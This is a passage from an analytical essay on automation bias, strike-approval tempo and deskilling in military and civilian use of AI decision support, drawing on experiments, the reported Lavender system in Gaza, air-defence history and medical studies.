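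The comparison also cannot show that training made the cadets more careful. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became widely familiar in between, though Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets also differed from the civilians in skill as well as schooling. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so part of the civilians' apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But in the same regression, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets.

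The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because the researchers did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Israeli strike approvals and Australian gunners

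For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), the study of strike approvals mentioned earlier, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people closer to actual targeting. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who considered possible strikes based on intelligence from either the machine or human analysts. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human analysts, and this preference was strongest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

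The preference weakened when the researchers showed more of the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduced on his security blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the milder claim that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

These results are hard to reconcile with the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, since participants approved fewer strikes recommended by the machine than by human analysts. But the difference in approval rates does not show which group judged well. Participants may have been too suspicious of the machine, or they may have been suitably careful with it and too trusting of human analysts. Likewise, if people approved more machine-backed strikes after an explanation showed them the sources, that was an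 improvement only if the additional strikes were sound.

According to one of Schneier's readers, the paper's tables also show that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, the decision to strike depends partly on traits and attitudes the officer had before any intelligence arrived, as supporters of the exposure claim would expect.

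*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes simulations that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and other Australian researchers ran in 2024 with 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each of twelve clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

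The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference, but the object the stranger carried mattered a great deal. In one of the two series, trainees made the correct decision much less often when he held a camera than when he held a rifle, meaning they shot people who posed no threat. This was an obvious weakness in human judgment that the software neither caused nor corrected.

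Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. They had also warned everyone that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, their estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects in either direction. A gunner who can see the camera feed also needs the label less than a commander who has only a target file.

The most senior officers in this research rated their trust in AI without having to act on any advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, many of whom had decades of service. He showed them randomly assembled descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and asked how much they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68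 when people and the machine shared control, 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous, and 0.47 for systems that put the most civilians at risk.

Senior officers do not describe themselves as uncritical, but what they say about trust may not reliably predict what they do. In an earlier article, whose title begins *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust. An officer may doubt a recommendation and still approve it because the commander wants the system used, or because the officer has no better information.

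### Civilians who take the chatbot's answer

Recent civilian experiments have found much more deference. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

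Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8 percent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than that of people working alone, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

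Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one operation but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 79.8 percent figure exaggerates the harm, because most people working alone got these problems wrong anyway, and the chatbot's false answer was the one intuition already suggested. A better measure is the fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, about 14 percentage points. That is still serious, since it is nearly a third of the answers people would have gotten right by themselves.

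Shaw and Nave also had no group that received the same answers from a person, so they can't show that people surrender more readily to a chatbot than to a confident colleague. Shaw argues that human experts show uncertainty and admit the limits of their knowledge, whereas AI "carries few markers of doubt". This is plausible. If it is right, part of the problem is how the machine presents its advice, which its designers could change.

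Across all the problems for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, the Wharton participants took that answer about 42 percent of the time (0.528 × 0.798), compared with 18 percent for the civilians in the aircraft study. The 79.8 percent figure, more than four times the aircraft study's, covers only the problems on which people chose to ask the chatbot. The tasks may explain much of the gap between 42 and 18 percent. In the aircraft study, people had to answer first and had a guide for checking, while the Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem.

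An older experiment with professionals suggests that a better machine can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications using algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because the worse one kept its users alert. People in the Wharton research still followed a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, but nobody told them when it had erred. Poor advice probably keeps people alert only if they find out that it is poor.

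In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The newer Wharton figures are broadly consistent with this. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the problems overall, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. The chatbot would have scored about 51 percent by itself, so people with access to it had mostly stopped adding any accuracy of their own.

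### Whether the fault lies with people

Kahn and colleagues see misplaced trust as mainly a human failing. They base this view partly on a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. They reason that greater accuracy can hardly make a machine worse, so the problem must lie with its users. The opinion article *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, in the online newspaper The Insider, goes further and calls human incompetence the main danger of military AI.

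The same finding supports the other side at least as well. If people check less when the machine is consistently accurate, then they would have searched harder with a less reliable aid, or with none. Software that works exactly as designed can therefore cause an officer to stop looking. That effect may be worth accepting, because a very accurate aid can prevent more mistakes than it causes.

Much of the other evidence points to influences outside the individual officer. Cadets responded to a description of how well the adviser had been tested, and Israeli personnel responded to how much source information the screen showed. Designers and senior commanders control both. Kahn and colleagues accept part of this when they make an exception for procedures that demand uncritical trust. The finding that cadets responded almost equally to machines and people supports their view better, but it comes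 from one survey of students.

### Training, explanations and other remedies

Governments have mostly settled on training as the remedy for automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, pledging to train personnel to understand the systems and to reduce that risk. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not prove that training works.

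A short introductory course on AI might turn a wary officer into an overconfident one. In their nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. The effect of training is an inference, because the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

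Explanations can also increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. The title of an earlier paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), states the second of these effects. For example, if software outlines a launch tube it has detected in an image, an analyst can look at the outline and see whether a tube is there. If the software instead reports a 93 percent match with known launchers, the analyst learns how confident to be but has nothing to check.

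Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, as the cadets had to. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It takes longer, because somebody has to study every file properly, and forces often buy the software to save that time.

Shaw and Nave obtained the clearest improvement in a later experiment with 450 people. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, against 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, at 92.2 percent against 87.6 percent. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, whereas a general warning might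 only have made them suspicious of all advice. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Real targeting rarely provides such prompt feedback, but exercises could, if instructors mixed false nominations with real ones and showed officers their scores afterwards.

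Letting people adjust the machine's output, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, makes them more willing to use its advice. This counters algorithm aversion, which helps when the machine is better than its users, but it doesn't help them notice when the machine is wrong.

### From a questionnaire to a war

None of these participants was tired from weeks of operations, had a general waiting for an answer, or was making decisions that could kill anyone. On its project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa describes the Israeli study as an "experimental survey". One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Lushenko acknowledges that his own survey did not reproduce the limited sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

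Some of the missing conditions would probably increase reliance on machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load. Repetition may matter even more. The adviser in the aircraft study was wrong about as often as it was right, and each person encountered it at most ten times. Nobody would field a targeting system that inaccurate. An officer who has watched a good system succeed for months has far more reason to stop checking, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that many people would.

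Danger may make people less willing to rely on machines. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, although drone operators contested it. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct computer output under extreme stress before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

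A junior officer may approve a machine's recommendation because her commander has praised the system, or reject it because he distrusts computers. She may also defer to the machine in the hope of sharing the blame. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which deferring to a machine protects a person from guilt if things go badly. Surveys are poorly suited to measuring that motive because participants don't have to live with having killed the wrong people. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments, along with studies of sergeants and of officers in mid-career and later.

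Short experiments can also miss effects that continue after the advice stops. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites work in which people later reproduced an AI's biases in judgments they made without it. This harm differs from skill decay, because someone can pick up a machine's errors without losing any ability.

The experiments are good evidence that people, including future officers, can resist wrong machine advice and do not always trust machines more than colleagues. But they don't measure how often people would follow wrong advice in combat. West Point's 8.3 percent, for example, is not an estimate of how often an officer would approve a wrong target after approving a thousand correct ones. Press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds don't necessarily contradict the caution in *Black Box Warfare*,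 because an officer with so little time may approve a target without trusting the machine.

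## Speed, volume and the time left for judgment

An officer who doubts a recommendation can act on her doubt only if she has time to look into it. Critics of military AI therefore have an argument that doesn't depend on officers trusting machines too much. They argue that software leaves less time for each decision, increases the number of decisions and selects what the officer sees, until she approves every strike without judging any of them.

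These effects reinforce one another. An officer with 12 files and four hours has 20 minutes for each, which is enough to open the original drone footage. If software sends her 120 files in the same four hours, she has two minutes for each and will probably read only the summary. The same software proposed the target and wrote the summary, so she is no longer checking the proposal against independent evidence.

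*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes this as a gradual change. At first the software gathers data and makes recommendations, and the operator clearly makes the decision. As the software does more of the filtering and ranking, she becomes a supervisor who keeps her authority but has less time to reflect. When the system is more autonomous still, people have most of their influence when they design and authorise it. Annett and Giordano also fear that commanders will learn the results of a strike from the same data systems that recommended it, and so mistake the software's consistency for success. The essay refers to "measurable cognitive effects" but reports no measurements, so it describes how judgment could erode without showing that it has.

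The warning to Congress that Oliverio reported, that human approval may not ensure control, came from a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses were from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. If targeting does happen faster than people can check it, even an honest and sceptical officer will fail, and teaching her about automation bias will not help.

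### Air-defence crews

Air-defence crews have worked with fast machines for longer than almost anyone else in the armed forces. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and examines four kinds of system that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft by mistake.

Many of these systems exist because people were too slow. In the 1970s navies concluded that their defences could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so developers built close-in weapons that can track and fire automatically as a ship's last line of defence. Russia's S-400, a longer-range system, takes an estimated 9 to 10 seconds to respond and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. John Hawley, who has studied the American Patriot system, writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to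 take part directly.

Bode and Watts call human control over such systems "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the speed and complexity prevent the operator from deliberating. Over the decades, each upgrade has also automated another task, making human control less meaningful. The operator now mostly watches, but when something goes wrong she must understand the whole situation within seconds. Bode and Watts argue that her control is meaningful only if she knows how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understands what is happening around her, and can question the system's choice. They consider rigorous training necessary but insufficient.

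The first sense describes a loss of control, which can happen even to an operator with excellent judgment. The second is closer to the claim that automation degrades judgment, but proving it would take a record of how well crews told friend from enemy before and after each upgrade. Bode and Watts had to rely on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and the rules under which crews use these weapons are mostly secret. Their case studies also start from disasters, such as the Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft, so they can show how supervision fails but not how often.

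Ship defence also weakens Bode and Watts's argument, because when a missile is seconds away, a crew without automation will shoot too late. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a task where having a human in the loop can make results worse. Bode and Watts have a better argument about what happens outside air defence. They think that decades of air defence have taught armed forces to regard a minimal human role as appropriate. A role that makes sense against a missile is much harder to justify against a family house, because a house doesn't move and there is more time to decide.

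### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of such a role on the attacking side is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Lantos Commission included in its hearing record. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system that scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find people who resemble them. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

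These officers say that in earlier wars the army targeted only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check evidence about each one at length. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

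A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake.

This check could not have caught most of the errors B. described. He said they usually arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass a test for a male voice. An officer with 20 minutes and the same instructions would have caught no more of them. The review time was therefore short partly because the army had asked its officers only to check for a male voice, which took 20 seconds.

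If one in ten identifications was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with no such affiliation. That rate applied only to the sample, and nobody outside the military has audited it. B. said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets, under constant pressure from above to produce more. The system scored the people added this way as less likely to be militants. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the system more likely to flag civilians.

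The choice of warning signs is another source of error. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests treating frequent changes of phone or address as signs of militancy. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that in a devastated territory, such changes may only show that someone is trying to survive. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though the organization lacked full access to Lavender's inputs.

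The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. Two said that during the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilians to die for each junior militant, whereas before the war it had allowed none. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because families were at home. He said the army later raised it again.

### The army's answer, and the settings behind the scores

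The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and assess expected civilian harm case by case.

Parts of the army's statement are hard to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's intelligence AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold for attack, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He thinks the two accounts are compatible because the army described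 how the tools are meant to work, while the officers described how they used them after October 7. If nobody does the analysis that should follow a database search, the database is in effect being used to approve targets.

A third reading emphasises the settings people choose. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for RUSI, a London defence think tank, explains that a model produces only a probability, so somebody has to decide how much certainty a strike requires. Commanders also set the casualty limits, as American commanders did in earlier wars, though the reported Israeli limits were much higher. Sylvia concludes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices".

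Each account supports a different answer. If the army's account is right, analysts judged every target for themselves and Lavender did not weaken their review. The deaths would then have resulted from commanders' decisions about what to strike and how many civilians to endanger.

If the officers are right, scrutiny got worse after the software arrived. B. said that officers checked Lavender's output at first but later confirmed only that the target was a man. This seems to support the claim that automation degrades judgment, but superiors authorised the change after a test, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it. Kahn and colleagues, who see over-reliance as mainly a human failing, exempt cases of this kind. The baseline is also uncertain, because the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and has no earlier record of how well officers identified them unaided.

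Sylvia's reading seems closest to the claim that automation exposes existing weaknesses, since permissive commanders would be permissive with any tool. But that is a conclusion about blame, and the software could still have made a large difference. In an earlier war, a commander who lowered his standards would have had to wait while analysts built a case against each additional person. With a score for nearly everyone in Gaza, he could lower the threshold and get new names at once, which amplifies the effect of his lower standards. Sylvia also attributes the hurried reviews partly to automation bias, alongside fatigue and pressure to approve targets, so human choices were probably not the only problem.

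B. said that everyone in his unit had lost people on October 7, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Critics should take this reason seriously, because grieving analysts might have made more mistakes than Lavender did. But B. also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier", and fewer people may stop to question a killing that is easier to carry out.

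### What the pace of the bombing shows

If the officers are right that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, the fastest bombing came before that approval, which complicates the claim that Lavender drove the bombing. Israel's air force announced that it had hit 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 in the first 100, or about 860 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives the army's figure of 15,000 targets by November 10, 35 days into the war. The average after the first 100 hours was therefore about 370 a day.

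Other software may have contributed to that early pace. The Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, was already in use, and Elliott assumes that intelligence staff had validated some of the targets before the war. But software probably made more difference later, by allowing the bombing to continue after those targets ran out. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, says in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that in earlier campaigns Israel would run out of known combatants and legitimate objectives. In this war it struck roughly 25,000 targets in two months.

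Elliott also tried to estimate how carefully lawyers could have reviewed the first wave. From an estimate of at most 50 lawyers at the relevant headquarters, he guessed that about 10 were on duty for targeting at any time, and he found it implausible that so few could review 36 targets an hour diligently. Those figures still give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, about fifty times as long as B. spent. Keeping up that pace through a 12-hour shift would be exhausting, and a difficult case could take far longer, but his figures alone do not show that the lawyers skipped their work.

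In a reply published below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that commanders with good legal training can settle many cases themselves. He also said he had reviewed thousands of files, and that his concerns had several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. This is only one man's recollection, but it supports a premise the degradation argument depends on, that careful review catches mistakes others miss. If a faster process leaves lawyers out, some of those mistakes will get through.

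### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran raised the same question for the United States. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the campaign. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that multiple sources told CNN that Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said much the same in The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). Neither statement specifies how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

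A large enough staff could examine a thousand strikes in a day. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 333 hours, which is the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The average time available for each strike is the staff's total working hours divided by the number of strikes.

| Reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 minutes |
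| 20 | 9.6 minutes |
| 42 | About 20 minutes |
| 125 | 1 hour |

The second row has as many people as the Army's Maven cell. With the 2,000 people of the 2003 cell, an eight-hour shift would provide 16 hours of work per target. Most of those people were surely not checking other people's conclusions, so scrutiny fell much less than staffing did. But a force that uses software to cut its staff also cuts the hours in which somebody might notice a mistake. It could keep some of those people as reviewers and still save a lot of labour.

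Extra staff can solve only part of the problem. If one general had to approve all 1,000 strikes, he would have 86 seconds for each, even if he worked all 24 hours of the day. He can delegate, but then nobody may be weighing the campaign as a whole. Experienced reviewers are also scarce, and an army cannot train more of them in the week before a war.

Many of the Iranian targets may have been ready long before the first day, since an attacker who chooses when to begin can prepare in advance. Suppose planners had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets and needed five minutes to update each file, while the 200 new ones took an hour each. The work would take about 267 hours, which about 33 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Dividing 24 hours by the number of strikes is therefore a poor way to estimate how much thought went into each one.

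Early preparation is also risky, because a careful review can go out of date. Elliott argues that a force should estimate civilian harm again before striking a target it validated earlier. Five minutes might be enough to confirm that a missile battery is still in place, but not to discover that a building's use has changed. Officials named outdated intelligence as one factor in the Minab school strike. An investigator would need to know when someone last examined each file properly and what that person could see.

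### Restraint when targets are cheap

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that making targets easier to identify erodes what they call the principle of restraint, the practice of attacking less than the law permits. In their illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would identify 18,250 in a year, more than 180 times as many. Even perfect review of each strike would not solve this problem, because every target could be lawful.

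Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, described a similar jump, from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day of the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* stresses that he was counting targets produced, not strikes. His daily figure also comes from a short operation, so it cannot be multiplied by 365 to get an annual rate.

The laws of war may not account for total civilian deaths because, as Ben Daniel observes, they apply to attacks one at a time. Suppose a force carries out 500 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians, and a lawyer correctly finds each one proportionate to the military gain. The strikes would be expected to kill 2,000 civilians in total, without anyone having decided whether the campaign as a whole was worth those deaths.

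A commander with plenty of targets can avoid asking which ones matter, a question he would have to face if they were scarce. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said it seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. He may have been as able as ever to assess any one of those people, but he does not seem to have asked whether the army should be attacking them.

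Bombing depends on the supply of munitions as well as targets. Another Israeli officer said that the army stopped bombing junior militants en masse mainly because it wanted to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. A large supply of targets could even encourage restraint, since a force with 50 candidates a day and enough bombs for ten could choose the ten that put the fewest civilians at risk. But according to the Gaza accounts, the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it considered guided ones too expensive for them.

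Shereshevsky and Shany discuss tightening the law in response. States could presume a software-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. He also calls the argument theoretical.

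An exchange reported from the start of the Gaza war suggests that an army without such software might still destroy nearly as much. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked two days in why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

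Ben Daniel takes this as evidence that the leaders intended the bombing and AI gave them the means. But it also shows that the prime minister was willing to bomb without targets. With less software, the army might have struck fewer places, or it might have bombed more indiscriminately. One of Abraham's sources thought that bombing even Lavender's low-ranking targets was more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence, as the army had done. Still, a shortage of approved targets gave the chief of staff a reason to refuse in this exchange, and software that produces targets quickly takes that reason away.

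### Who sets the pace

Defenders of the software can reply that commanders choose the tempo, and in Gaza this was largely true. Elliott points out that Israel had no troops in the territory on October 8, so rocket fire was the main urgent threat that strikes could remove. He doubts that all 3,600 early targets were active launch sites, and most of those that were not could presumably have waited for further review. The pressure to move quickly came from politicians and senior officers, and the software did not require anyone to approve a target in 20 seconds.

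Even when commanders set the pace, software matters because it changes which choices they can carry out. A general who demands 400 new targets a day from human analysts will soon learn that they cannot supply them. With a scoring system, he can have them, along with a human approval for each. The commander's role in setting the pace is therefore a good argument against the idea that machines force people to hurry, but it does little to refute the claim that they amplify existing weaknesses. It also suggests capping the number of targets that each reviewer may approve in a shift, which would not require changing the software.

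Enemies also force commanders to act quickly. Lyngaas explains the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's term for the cycle of decisions in battle, in which the side that finishes first has an advantage. The need for speed is decisive when a missile is incoming, and it also matters when a launcher is about to drive away or soldiers are under fire. Cox notes that armies already use shorter procedures for such cases and require no formal estimate of collateral damage when a strike defends troops. But having to hurry some decisions doesn't mean a force must hurry all of them. For any given target, an officer can ask what would be lost by waiting an hour, which is usually very little if the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years.

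Over a whole campaign, striking quickly can matter even when the targets cannot move. A force that destroys an enemy's fixed radars and command posts on the first day may lose fewer of its own people on the second. A commander has to weigh that benefit against the additional mistakes that come with speed. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", and that the present approach is to sprint.

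The most hopeful reply is that machines can free time for thought. An officer might spend 30 minutes collecting the material for a target and 10 minutes judging it. If software cuts the collecting to 5 minutes, she can spend 35 minutes on judgment and finish in the same 40 minutes, or she can keep judging for 10 minutes and get through more than twice as many targets. Her superiors decide which she does. Some of the saved time should also go into checking the software, a step Annett and Giordano expect forces to be tempted to skip.

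In Gaza, by the officers' account, most of the time saved went into producing more targets. One officer defended this by saying that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one had to accept mistakes about the others. It makes sense to focus scarce attention on the most important cases, but he judged importance by a target's value to the enemy. An army that wanted to prevent mistakes would have had its analysts check the files most likely to be wrong, starting with those for phones that had recently changed hands.

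## Loss of skill through long use

Extra time helps an officer only if she still knows how to check a file. People keep a skill by using it, and software now does much of the work that used to give her practice. Her skill could therefore decay even if she has never followed a wrong recommendation. This is the long-term form of the claim that automation degrades judgment.

### What the routine cases were for

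*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial processes, gives the classic account of how operators lose skill through long use of automation. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator needs practice to take over well, but the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

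Bainbridge notes that experienced operators change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how to control a process also fades with disuse, because people recall best what they use often. Operators build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Someone who only monitors an automated process also lacks a clear picture of its current state. Operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

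Suppose software in a targeting cell classifies 95 of every 100 vehicles and passes the 5 doubtful ones to an analyst. She used to examine all 100, and the easy ones taught her what an ordinary lorry looks like, which she has to know to notice an odd one. Now she sees only the 5 hard cases.

### Skills that never form

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Those who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", which their successors could not be expected to have. Medical researchers now call losing a skill "deskilling" and never acquiring one "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) lists both alongside "mis-skilling", in which people learn a machine's mistakes.

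An armed force could take a long time to notice never-skilling. If careers last 20 years and recruits join at a steady rate, half the officers will still have trained without the software ten years after it arrives. Those officers will probably hold the senior posts, and their competence may hide what the younger half cannot do.

Automation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), beginners learned to stitch a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group even in tests without the guidance. But these trainees still made every stitch themselves. Software that shows a lieutenant how an expert would examine an image might teach him in the same way, but software that only labels the image leaves him little to practise.

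### Airline pilots

Pilots have supervised automated cockpits for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the level of automation, from full autopilot to flying by hand on raw instrument readings, and counted significant errors.

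The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern in pilots returning from a break. They kept well-learned motor skills but within months got worse at recalling procedures, making calculations and keeping their bearings.

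This is a concern for military staffs, whose work relies almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded. But the simulator study was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to depend on automation, so some of them may always have been poor navigators. Researchers also disagree about hand control, since a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann linked heavy automation to weaker manual flying.

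### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the study could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

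The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations on days without it, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

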